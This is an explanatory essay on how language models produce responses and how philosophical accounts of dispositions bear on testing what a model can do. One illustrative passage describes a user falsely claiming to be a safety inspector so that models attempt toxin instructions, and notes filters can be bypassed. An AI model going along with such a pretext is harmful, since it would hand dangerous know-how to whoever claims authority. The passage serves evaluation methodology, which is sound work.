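# What it means for a language model to be able to respond in a given way, and how its responses bear on the question

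## How a language model produces a response

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build these programs from very large collections of writing, and people use them to answer questions, draft documents, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Companies, regulators and researchers therefore want to know what a particular model can do, such as whether it can add, pass a bar exam, or explain how to make a toxin. The evidence is a finite amount of generated text, but any answer covers far more than anyone has observed. For example, there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and no limit to the ways of asking for their sum, so the claim that a model can add two-digit numbers is mostly about questions that nobody will ever ask it.

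Judging what a language model is able to do from its responses requires a definition of ability and some care about evidence. It also requires understanding how responses are produced, because chance and several components besides the model affect the result.

### From a context to probabilities

In everyday speech, a "language model" is the assistant that a person chats with. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) also defines the term in a narrower, technical sense, as a system that assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. In the book's example, the words so far are "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

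A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while words in other languages often take several. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the German word "Energieinhalt" (energy content) is split into three. Every model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens. The context is everything the model receives before it responds (instructions, earlier conversation and the question), arranged as a single sequence of tokens.

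A neural network turns the context into probabilities through a very large amount of arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network is then a mathematical function that gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same context. An instruction or a worked example in the prompt changes the input to this function but does not change the function itself.

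The network first computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any real number. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This produces probabilities that add up to one, and at this stage every token has a probability above zero, even one that would be absurd in context.

In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over trillions of tokens of text so that the network gives more probability to the token that comes next in the text. Later training adjusts the same weights using instructions paired with good responses, pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, and problems whose answers a program can check.

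### From probabilities to a text

The network gives a probability for every token, and a separate procedure, called the sampling rule, picks one of them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) therefore warns against the common description of a model as predicting the next best word.

Aboulalaâ compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart at a line of length one. The line is divided into pieces, one for each token, and each piece is as long as its token's probability. The dart lands at a random point, and the token whose piece it hits is added to the text. Pure sampling uses the probabilities exactly as the network gave them, and it is the only rule whose texts follow the model's own probabilities exactly. Most systems in public use change the probabilities before choosing a token.

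One way to change them is temperature. It divides every score by a number *T* before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula raises each original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, high probabilities grow and low ones shrink, and as T approaches 0 the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding, and it needs no random draw. Above 1, the probabilities become more even. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 as a common setting for factual tasks, 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing and 0 for code and mathematics. These are rules of thumb, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the search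 for a good temperature as ad hoc experimentation for each application.

Other rules remove the less likely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, commonly 0.9 to 0.95, so the set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and large when it is spread more widely. Min-p keeps every token that is at least, say, a tenth as likely as the top one. Removing unlikely tokens matters because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single bad token can spoil the rest of the text. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens would then contain about fifteen of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about one in four million.

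That dependence arises because the procedure repeats. The sampled token is added to the end of the context, and the network runs again on the longer context, until a special token marking the end of the text is sampled or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Seven tokens in a row with a probability of 0.45 each have a combined probability of about 0.0037, or roughly one in 270.

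### Responses, response types and the response distribution

A response is one text that a model generates in one context. The response distribution assigns a probability to each response the model could give in that context under a fixed sampling rule. It is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens.

Questions about ability are rarely about one exact text. A person who asks a model to add two numbers wants the right answer and does not much care whether it comes alone, in a sentence or after a paragraph of working. A response type is a class of texts that count as responding in the same way, such as all the texts that give 57 as the answer. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in it.

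An example with invented numbers shows how the three fit together. The question, "What is 23 + 34?", comes from two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. Suppose that under pure sampling a model's first token is "57" with probability 0.80, "The" with probability 0.12, "58" with probability 0.03, and some other token with probability 0.05. Suppose also that every text beginning with "57" gives 57 as its answer, that nine in ten texts beginning with "The" go on to do so, and that no others do. The response type "answers 57" then has probability

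0.80 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.908.

No single response is that likely. The bare text "57" has a probability of at most 0.80, and a tester whose marking program accepted only that exact text would report a markedly worse result than one who read the answers, though both had tested the same distribution. This happens in practice. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding test on which GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, seemed to get worse between two updates. The apparent decline came from a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the test's success condition did not allow for. Somebody has to draw the boundary of a response type, and hard cases turn up quickly: a text that opens with "58" and then corrects itself to 57 might count or might not. (The example supposes that there are no such texts.)

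The 0.908 figure also applies only to pure sampling. If we assume, again for illustration, that the remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over fifty tokens, we can work out the first token's probabilities and see how much they depend on the rule.

| Sampling rule | "57" | "The" | "58" | All other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure sampling | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
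| Temperature 2 | 0.299 | 0.116 | 0.058 | 0.528 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.870 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Min-p with a floor of one tenth would cut at 0.08 and give the same row as top-p. With the same weights, the model opens with "57" every time under one rule and less than a third of the time under another. At temperature 2, the fifty stray tokens are together more likely than the right answer, though each was very unlikely to begin with. Under top-p, the probability of the response type would rise to about 0.987 if the nine in ten stayed the same, but it probably would not, because top-p also applies to every token after "The". A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sampling rule.

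### Which system has the ability

Someone who reports that "the model" can add 23 and 34 might mean the weights, the weights together with a sampling rule, or a whole product with its instructions, filters and tools. These can differ in how often they give the right answer. A product that passes sums to a calculator will give 57 almost every time, even if the network alone is poor at arithmetic. But if a product's instructions forbid arithmetic, it may almost never give 57, however often the weights would give it without those instructions.

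Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each token in the vocabulary. For them, a name such as "GPT-4" refers to an architecture and a set of weights, regardless of the hardware. They count everything else as background conditions, which the tester fixes: the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the temperature and the rest of the sampling rule, the wording of the prompt, any instructions the developer inserts before the user's first message, content filters, and outside programs that run code the model has written. Their main reason is that testers already treat these things as adjustable. This choice also makes sense of tests that read the token probabilities directly instead of using generated text.

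The tokenizer is hard to classify. Developers train the weights with one particular tokenizer, which suggests that it is part of the model. Harding and Sharadin reply that researchers sometimes vary it, and that on one set of abstract puzzles, a non-standard way of splitting the input into tokens significantly improved the results. Their general rule is that it makes sense to count a feature as part of a model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in every test of that model. On this view, a system that chains together many calls to a network can count as a new model.

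Oddly, the rule makes the boundary of the model depend on what testers happen to do. Read strictly, it puts the tokenizer outside the model if even one researcher uses an unusual one. Harding and Sharadin would probably accept this, since they call the choice of boundary "largely conventional" and want the convention that best serves the purposes of testing. They also allow for claims about a model in a particular deployment. For example, the user of a web application can change only the prompt, so a claim about what the model can do there holds the developer's other settings fixed.

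In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish four systems that a test might examine: the raw function, the deployed model with its instructions, sampling rule and safety filters, the model in a running exchange with its users, and the full product with retrieval tools and fact-checkers. (They call the raw function the "base model", a term Jurafsky and Martin reserve for a model straight out of pretraining.) These systems have different dispositions, and no choice among them is correct for all purposes, so Voudouris and colleagues ask testers to state which one they are testing. They add that all testing should attend to the system that users meet, but that safety testing may have to examine the raw function more thoroughly, because a filter can block harmful text without removing the function's disposition to produce it.

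They object that researchers often publish scores that mix these layers without saying so. The problem is worst in studies where people try to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system, with a model's help. The outcome may depend more on the group's size, skill and motivation than on the model, in which case it is unclear whose ability the study has measured.

The two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Voudouris and colleagues cite Harding and Sharadin in support of their own demand that the subject be stated explicitly, and neither paper claims to have found a fact about where a model ends. The core function is a sensible default for comparing models, because it keeps the subject the same while testers try different prompts and sampling rules. It is a rather poor choice for a company deciding whether to release a product, because the public will use the product,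 not the core function alone. Further training also fits the default poorly. Testers sometimes train a model a little more before testing it and treat this training as another background condition, but the training changes the weights, and by Harding and Sharadin's own criterion different weights make a different model.

### What a tester can see

A tester's access determines which of these systems they can examine. An outside tester usually reaches a commercial model through a web page or a programming interface and sees text. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens and let the tester set the temperature. The tester may be unable to see the developer's inserted instructions or any calls to an outside search system. Harding and Sharadin think this lack of information seriously hinders testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) accepts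 that testers often cannot get the architecture and weights, but asks them to report what they can: the model's name and version, whether it is open or closed, whether anyone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for some purpose), and how far the results vary with the temperature and the random seed (the number used to start the sequence of random draws).

Someone who holds a model's weights can observe much more than an outsider can. For most commercial models the holder is the developer, but for an open-weight model, whose weights are published, it can be anyone with enough computing power. The holder can read the exact probability of every token in any context, and can multiply these probabilities to get the exact probability of any given text. The holder can also inspect the numbers the network computes on the way to its scores, change the sampling rule, remove the filters and instructions,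 or train the model further. Whether this access makes an ability observable is a separate question, and even some features of the response distribution can only be estimated. In the invented example, the network computes the 0.80 for "57" directly. The figure of nine in ten among texts that begin with "The" depends on the probabilities of far too many texts to add up, so the holder has to estimate it by generating a sample of those texts and counting, as an outsider would.

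## Dispositions to respond

A response distribution is a fact about what a model would do in a context, whether or not anyone ever supplies that context. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions, and their usual example is fragility. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Nobody can see fragility the way they can see that an apple is red, as Voudouris and colleagues point out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that a thing can have a disposition whatever it actually does, and Nelson Goodman called such properties "ethereal" in comparison with size and shape.

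### The conditional analysis

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to tie words like "soluble" to observation with a rule: if a thing goes into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule gives no verdict on a lump of sugar that stays dry. A similar rule for language models would give no verdict on any question that nobody has asked, which is nearly all of them. Later philosophers therefore defined dispositions by what would happen:

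A thing is disposed to do R in C if and only if it would do R were C to hold.

This is the simple conditional analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gilbert Ryle (1949), Goodman (1954) and W. V. Quine (1960) among those who endorsed it outright. Ryle thought a disposition consisted only of such conditional facts. According to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ryle held that a glass's brittleness is merely the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. On that view, calling a model disposed to answer 57 describes what it would do and says nothing about its weights.

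The analysis works only once we specify C and R, and ordinary words don't fully specify them. A fragile thing should break when struck, but the word "fragile" doesn't settle whether it should also break when twisted or shaken, or whether a house of cards breaks when it collapses. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) separates the question of which C and R a word like "fragile" refers to from the question of what it is to be disposed to do R in C. The first question also arises for "can add". We settle R by drawing the boundary of the response type, and C by choosing which ways of asking count. Many disputes about whether a model "can" do something arise because people have settled C or R differently.

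### Tests that change what they test

The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples even when C and R are clear. C. B. Martin published the first kind in 1994. In his example, a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. A dead wire is connected to a machine, the "electro-fink", that makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, so the simple analysis counts it as live, even though it is dead until touched. The machine can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead on contact. Lewis observes that a sensitive, fast circuit-breaker could be a reverse electro-fink. He calls a disposition finkish if testing it would make it vanish, and he allows for finkish lacks, where the test supplies the missing disposition.

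Testing a model with examples in the prompt looks like a case of finkish lack, in which the test gives a thing the disposition it lacked. Suppose a tester invents a code for writing dates and wants to know whether a model can use it. The prompt gives five dates with their coded forms, then a sixth date without one, and the model codes the sixth correctly. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe this capacity to carry on a pattern as a main reason for the enthusiasm about such models. The tester cannot conclude that the model would have used the code without the examples, since the examples may have taught it the code.

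Whether this is a fink depends on which system the tester has in mind. The examples don't change the weights, so for the core function they are part of C. The function was always disposed to code the sixth date given five examples, and perhaps never disposed to do so given none. These claims are compatible, and neither refutes the simple analysis. A running conversation, by contrast, changes state when the examples arrive and gains a disposition it lacked before. The same thing happens, less visibly, when a tester asks twenty questions in one conversation and gives the right answer after each, so that the later questions test a system that the earlier answers have partly taught.

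Further training is a fink in the strict sense, even for the core function, because it changes the weights. If a tester trains a model on a few thousand coded dates and the model then codes new ones correctly, that is direct evidence about the trained weights. To apply it to the original weights, the tester also has to argue that the training brought out an ability they already had.

### Masks and mimics

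A glass wrapped in good packing material would not break if someone dropped the parcel, yet it seems as fragile as it was before. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird put forward cases like this, in which something prevents the usual response to a stimulus without removing the disposition. Johnston calls the packing a "masker", and the term "mask" is now common.

Software that checks a model's text and withholds anything dangerous is a similar case. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile inside the box, and they warn against measuring its fragility instead of the fragility of the glass and box together. They add that a hard enough shake can still break the glass, so a tester who understands both the glass and the box can say more about either. An output filter, however, doesn't stop the model itself from producing R. The model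 generates the text, and the filter stops the product from delivering it to the user. An instruction in the context that forbids arithmetic is closer to packing material, because it leaves the weights unchanged but prevents the sum from appearing. A filter on incoming questions instead keeps C from reaching the model.

Some philosophers think masks are not counterexamples to the simple analysis. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, as the conditional predicts. Lewis says something similar about poisons and antidotes, and suspects that the disagreement may be only about "styles of book-keeping". The choice of style matters in practice for language models, because a report that a product "is not disposed to give instructions for making a toxin" and a report that it "is so disposed,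 but a filter masks this" can describe the same product. Only readers of the second report learn that the product could give the instructions if someone removed or bypassed the filter.

A mimic is a case in which R would happen in C although the disposition is absent. In Lewis's example, which he credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when something hits it. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if something hit it, but calling it fragile seems misleading at best.

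Like the Hater, the product around a model can produce the response itself. Suppose a developer stores the text "57" and the product returns it whenever a user types "23 + 34", without running the network. A user who sees only the answer would wrongly credit the model with doing the addition. Stored replies can be persuasive. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by matching key words to prepared replies, with a list of fallback replies for when nothing matched. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

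A calculator that the model calls is a harder case than a stored answer, because here the model does contribute something. Lewis thinks the concept of fragility includes a direct, standard process of breaking, which the Hater's intervention does not follow. Other concepts don't require a standard process. HIV kills by disabling the body's defences against other infections, and people still call it a lethal virus. So whether using a calculator undermines a claim of ability depends on the claim. "This product gives correct sums" can be true however the sums are produced, whereas the truth of "this network can add" depends on how they are produced. Lewis also describes Willie, a weak and peaceable man who is dangerous to cross because he has a very large brother. Lewis says the danger belongs to the brother. The calculator is like the brother if the claim is about the network, but it is part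 of the subject if the claim is about the whole product.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis's diagnosis of finks is that the simple analysis ignores what the thing is like inside. When a fragile glass breaks, two causes work together: the blow, and some property of the glass such as its structure. He calls that property the causal basis of the disposition. His repaired analysis, slightly simplified, is this:

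A thing is disposed to do R in condition C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B that, together with C, would cause it to do R if C held and the thing kept B for long enough.

"Intrinsic" means that the property concerns the thing itself and not its surroundings. The clause about keeping B deals with the live wire on a reversed electro-fink. That wire counts as live because it would conduct if it stayed as it is now, even though the machine would change it. The dead wire has no such property, so it still counts as dead. For a language model, the natural candidate for B is the weights together with the architecture. The repaired analysis then gives sensible results about further training, because what the original weights were disposed to do depends on what would happen if they stayed as they were.

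Lewis adds a requirement that B be the whole of the thing's own contribution to the effect. The date code shows why he needs it. Before any extra training, the model has weights that let it read English, and this property survives the training and helps cause the correct answers afterwards. Without the requirement, the untrained model would count as having a disposition to use the code. Lewis also considers and rejects a shorter version that keeps *everything* intrinsic fixed. A glass whose inner state could not change would not bend or vibrate under a blow, so it would not break. Likewise, a network has to compute something to respond, so only the weights can stay fixed, not every number inside the machine.

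Masks remain a problem for the repair, because a packed glass keeps its structure when someone drops the parcel and still does not break. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, accepts that the repair deals with finks but holds that it fails on masks, and offers a reformulation. Lewis's own answer is to describe C more fully, as "striking without packing". But he also insists that two things exactly alike inside, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the two positions, since the fuller description makes it possible to say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, even though an unpacked glass exactly like it inside plainly is.

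One could try to exclude all interference at once by adding "under normal conditions". Several philosophers have objected that, unless normal conditions are specified, this comes close to saying that the glass would break unless it didn't. The same problem arises for language models. If a model's defenders can attribute any wrong answer to an unspecified mask, no answer could count against the claim that the model can add. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no account built on conditionals yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

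Testers do not have to settle whether a thing's dispositions depend on its surroundings. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, suggests including the environment in the description of the triggering condition C, so that a match is disposed to light when someone strikes it in a room with oxygen. He concludes that a thing's dispositions depend partly on its surroundings, which Lewis would reject. But both sides can accept the same practical advice, which is to name the subject of a claim about a model and list the background conditions, including the instructions, filters and tools. Most of the disputed cases then become questions about what would happen under those conditions.

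### Dispositions that show only with some probability

Finks are contrived, and Hájek thinks an ordinary glass is enough to refute the simple analysis. Suppose a glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck. It is surely fragile, but he argues that it is false that it *would* break if struck, because there is a 10% chance that it would survive. Some philosophers reply that there is a fact about what would happen, though nobody can know it. In response, Hájek imagines that the glass is actually struck and survives. The conditional is then plainly false, but the glass was still fragile and survived by luck.

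The model in the earlier example, which answers 57 with probability 0.908 under pure sampling, is like such a glass. It is natural to call it disposed to answer 57, even though it won't do so every time someone asks. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so in any one context the simple conditional is again either true or false.

A disposition can fall short of "always" for reasons other than chance. Hájek also describes a fragile glass that would survive a blow to one small strong spot. Similarly, a model's response can depend on how a question is worded. One model might give the right sum with probability 0.9 under every wording, while another always gives it under nine wordings and never under the tenth. If a tester uses all ten wordings equally, both succeed 90% of the time. After a failure, asking again would often get the right sum from the first model, but would help with the second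 only if the user changed the wording.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do R in circumstances C if it would do R in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that fall under C. This analysis makes sense of "more fragile than", which a bare conditional such as "it would break if struck" cannot. But the cases are hard to count. There are infinitely many ways to strike a glass and no obvious way to weight them, and there is likewise no natural way to count the ways of asking a model for a sum.

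Voudouris and colleagues make the dependence on cases explicit by describing a disposition with a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the target behaviour, which for a language model is usually a response type. The vertical bar means "given". The letter π stands for the properties of the context that are supposed to affect whether v happens. For arithmetic, the suggested properties are the number of steps, the number of digits and how complicated the carrying is. The letter θ stands for the properties of the system that combine with π to produce the result. For a language model these include its architecture and weights, and nobody needs to know them in detail. The expression is the probability that this system shows the behaviour in a context with those properties. The sampling rule belongs in θ if the subject is the deployed model, and otherwise the tester has to fix it separately.

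If we keep the system fixed and vary π, we get a curve called the response function. For example, a hypothetical model might add two-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.99, four-digit numbers with probability 0.90, and eight-digit numbers with probability 0.30. On this account, the disposition is the whole pattern, and no single one of these probabilities is the model's ability to add. Estimating the curve from actual tests is a separate problem.

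The formula is less exact than it may look. A model has a response distribution for each fully specified context, but π lists only a few properties, which many contexts share. The probability is therefore an average over those contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. If wording affects the responses and π omits it, two careful testers can get different curves for the same model. Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of which properties of context matter for language models, and they regard identifying those properties as the main scientific task.

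Three commitments about dispositions come from a 1982 paper by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson. One is that a disposition has a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and of the context together cause the behaviour. This is Lewis's view, not Ryle's, and it distinguishes a disposition from a mere statistical regularity. Accepting it does not require knowing the mechanism. A tester can establish that longer sums cause more errors by varying the length and keeping the model fixed, without knowing how the network adds.

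Another commitment is that dispositions come in degrees, as one material can be more fragile than another. Voudouris and colleagues say that the probability of a response varies continuously. This is too strong for a model under greedy decoding, where the probability in a single context is either 0 or 1. The average over many contexts can still fall gradually, which is probably enough for their purposes.

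The remaining commitment is that systems are comparable even if nobody has tested them in identical contexts, which can hold only up to a point. Suppose one model is better at sums of up to five digits and another at longer ones. Their performance curves cross, and we can't say which is better at adding until we specify which sums matter. Voudouris and colleagues suggest comparing whole curves, or the point at which each falls below some threshold. Comparing whole curves would show the crossing, but comparing threshold points can hide it, because the model that stays above the threshold for longer sums may also make more mistakes on easy ones.

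### Demands, incentives and a refusal

Voudouris and colleagues use the same formula for two kinds of disposition, whose probabilities vary with different parts of π. A "capability", their word for an ability, is a disposition whose probability varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits. A propensity is one whose probability varies with incentives, broadly understood to include whether the request sounds justified, whether the user seems vulnerable and whether anyone appears to be watching. Block makes a related distinction between a disposition and a capacity, which a system may have without being disposed to use it.

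A refusal is a good test of the division. Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a toxin, and let v be a text that gives correct instructions. The probability of v is the probability that the model attempts an answer, multiplied by the probability that an attempt is correct. Take two invented models:

| | Attempts an answer | Correct, if it attempts | Gives correct instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
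| Model A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The two models look the same on this one question. Suppose the tester then keeps the difficulty constant and changes the incentives, for instance by having the user claim to be a safety inspector. If the claim persuades both models to attempt an answer every time without changing the quality of their attempts, model A's score rises to 0.80 and model B's only to 0.05. Model A's original low score came from a propensity and model B's from a lack of ability. Separating the two is useful because the tester could not have distinguished the models with a single question under a single framing.

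The division between demands and incentives works less well when the two change together. A complete, detailed recipe is harder to write than a vague outline, and also more obviously dangerous. A model may therefore give fewer correct answers as the task gets harder partly because it refuses more often, and the curve will look like a limit of ability. Refusing can also be difficult. If v is the refusal, its probability will depend on incentives and on how well the user has disguised the request, because a model that cannot recognise a dangerous question will not reliably refuse it. Refusal then varies with both parts of π, so the division seems to sort features of the context better than it sorts behaviours. Anyone making a claim about a refusal therefore has to say which features the tester varied.

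Voudouris and colleagues allow for some of this. They do not insist on exactly two kinds of disposition, and they mention the time available and the ambiguity of the prompt as other features that might matter. They also expect that the curve for a propensity may not simply rise or fall, since a system can be too honest for some purposes as well as too dishonest. Their illustration of honesty is a little confusing, however, because it tracks whether a system gives disallowed advice, which is closer to the refusal above than to telling the truth.

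### The guessing game

A single response can mislead for reasons unrelated to difficulty or incentives. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a person playing twenty questions with a chatbot. The person asks it to think of an object, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. When the person regenerates that last response, the chatbot sometimes names a quite different object that also fits.

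An honest human player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. The chatbot chose no object at the start. It produced each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and many objects remained possible until the sampling rule picked the tokens of a name. The physicist John Archibald Wheeler described a "surprise version" of the game in which nobody chooses an object beforehand, and *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) uses the resemblance in a web application that teaches students how language models work.

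Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A model either hosted a game of Hangman, which requires picking a secret word, or played a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, the experimenters copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed secret, and all were consistent with the conversation so far. A run counted as a success if the model had not given the secret away and then confirmed only the revealed secret. Four open-weight models that had access only to the visible conversation succeeded in 2% to 26% of 50 runs per condition. When the experimenters kept the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, the success rate rose to between 82% and 98% on Hangman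 but ranged from 16% to 82% on the illness task, so storing the secret was not always enough.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a system with access only to the visible conversation cannot both leave its secret undetermined by that conversation and always answer consistently with it. They argue that if two secrets fit the same conversation, some next question would call for different answers depending on the secret, but the system's probabilities of giving each answer would be the same whichever secret it had. The argument assumes that either could have been the secret. A program whose secret was always "jazz" would need no memory and would never contradict itself, because the secret would be part of the program. A model with a strong enough preference for one word in a given conversation could behave in much the same way.

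The regenerated answer is evidence about how the probabilities are spread, but what it shows depends on the sampling rule. Under greedy decoding, the chatbot would name the same object every time, even though it had chosen nothing at the start. Under pure sampling, a model that gives one object a probability of 0.99 would also nearly always repeat itself. In either case, a single answer is one draw from the response distribution. "It was a teapot" sounds like a report of a choice made ten questions ago, but it need not be one. Asking for 23 + 34 again usually produces 57 because most of the probability is on one response type. The chatbot in the guessing game has a stable disposition to name *some* object that fits, but not to name the teapot.

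Shanahan and colleagues note that storing the choice changes this. A chatbot that wrote its choice in a hidden monologue, and received that monologue again at each turn, could keep to one object. Its weights might be the same as before, but its context would be different.

### The model and the character

Shanahan and colleagues compare the undecided object to the character a chatbot plays. They argue that the chatbot never commits to one fully specified character, just as it never commits to one object. The context makes some characters more likely than others, and each new stretch of text narrows the range. They call these characters simulacra, and they call the model together with its sampling procedure and interface the simulator. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and there is no "true authentic voice" beneath the characters. Their discussion concerns models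 that have only been pretrained, so it applies less directly to products whose later training favours one helpful assistant.

It can be unclear whether a test reveals a disposition of the model or of a character it is portraying. Suppose a prompt introduces a schoolboy who always forgets to carry when adding, and then asks him for 27 + 34. The model continues the story and has the boy answer 51. With a different opening, the model would have answered 61, so it seems right to say that the model can carry even though the boy cannot.

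The formula p(v | π, θ) can describe characters like the schoolboy without settling whether they exist in any deeper sense. The features of the context that evoke him belong in π, and θ stays the same when the next conversation evokes an accountant. The model is disposed to answer 51 when the context describes such a boy and 61 when it describes a competent adult. People who speak of the boy's dispositions are describing the model's dispositions in the contexts that evoke him.

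A character can do worse than the model could, as the schoolboy does, but it cannot do better than the model could in any context. If the weights could not produce a proof in any context, a prompt that introduces a great mathematician will not produce it either. Shanahan and colleagues similarly say that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of its characters. It therefore makes sense to attribute an ability to the model and treat the character as one of the background conditions. Propensities, unlike abilities, have no such upper limit. One context may evoke a character who threatens the user and another a character who apologises, and neither shows what the model is "really" inclined to do. Anyone who claims that a model tends to be honest therefore has to specify in which contexts. For a released assistant, those are usually the ones in which the developer's instructions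 and training have made the assistant the most likely character.

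## Ability as distinct from possible output

In its weakest sense, "this model can answer 57" means that at least one of the texts the model could generate in that context gives 57 as the answer. Under pure sampling, this is true of every model, because every token has a probability above zero and so does every text up to the length limit. In this sense, a model asked for 23 + 34 can also answer 58 or reply with a soup recipe. Every language model can also write an undiscovered proof of a famous conjecture, provided that such a proof exists and fits within the length limit.

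Under greedy decoding, the same definition leads to the opposite extreme. Only one text is possible in each context, so a model can do only what it does, and one wrong answer to 23 + 34 proves that it cannot answer that question correctly. The definition is not much use if changing the decoding setting takes a model from being able to give any response to being able to give almost none.

### Success with enough tries

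Harding and Sharadin illustrate the triviality of the weakest definition with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any reply that a real model gives, so by this definition it can do everything that any language model can do. But Harding and Sharadin think very few claims of ability are true of it.

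What separates UNIFORM from a model that can add is how probable the right answer is. One common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Suppose each response to a question is correct with probability p, and the k responses are independent draws in the same context. The chance that one response is wrong is 1 − p, and the chance that all k are wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

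pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose UNIFORM has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, "57" is one of them, and the tester reads only the first token. Then p is 0.00001. The table compares UNIFORM with a poor model that is right one time in twenty and with the earlier invented model, which answers 57 with probability 0.908.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNIFORM | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.632 |
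| Poor model | 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.994 | nearly 1 |
| Earlier model | 0.908 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

With 100,000 draws, UNIFORM gets the sum right at least once about 63% of the time. If the answer took two tokens, the chance of getting it right at least once in 100,000 draws would fall to about 1 in 100,000, and a 63% chance would take ten billion draws. But for any p above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. A tester therefore learns little more from a high pass@k at an enormous k than from the weakest definition.

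Someone also has to find the correct response among the k. When a second program can check a model's code, a user can draw a hundred versions and keep one that passes, so pass@100 fairly describes what the user, the model and the checker accomplish together. With UNIFORM, the correct answer is entirely the checker's achievement, because anyone who can pick "57" out of 100,000 random tokens as the sum of 23 and 34 could find the sum without the tokens.

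Testers should sometimes worry about rare responses. Harding and Sharadin point out that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, people may care whether the model does it in any situation at all, and that the required reliability depends on the ability. If a product gives usable instructions for a toxin once in a thousand requests, somebody who sends a thousand requests has a 63% chance of getting them. That risk is a good reason to report the probability, but a weaker reason to say that the model is good at chemistry.

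### Reliable success under some conditions

The obvious fix is to require that the model succeed reliably. Harding and Sharadin start from a deliberately naive test, in which a model is asked one question under one set of background conditions and counts as having the ability if and only if it succeeds. They compare this to testing whether a man called Kevin can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries by showing him a single vase. He could get one right by luck, so a sensible tester would show him many.

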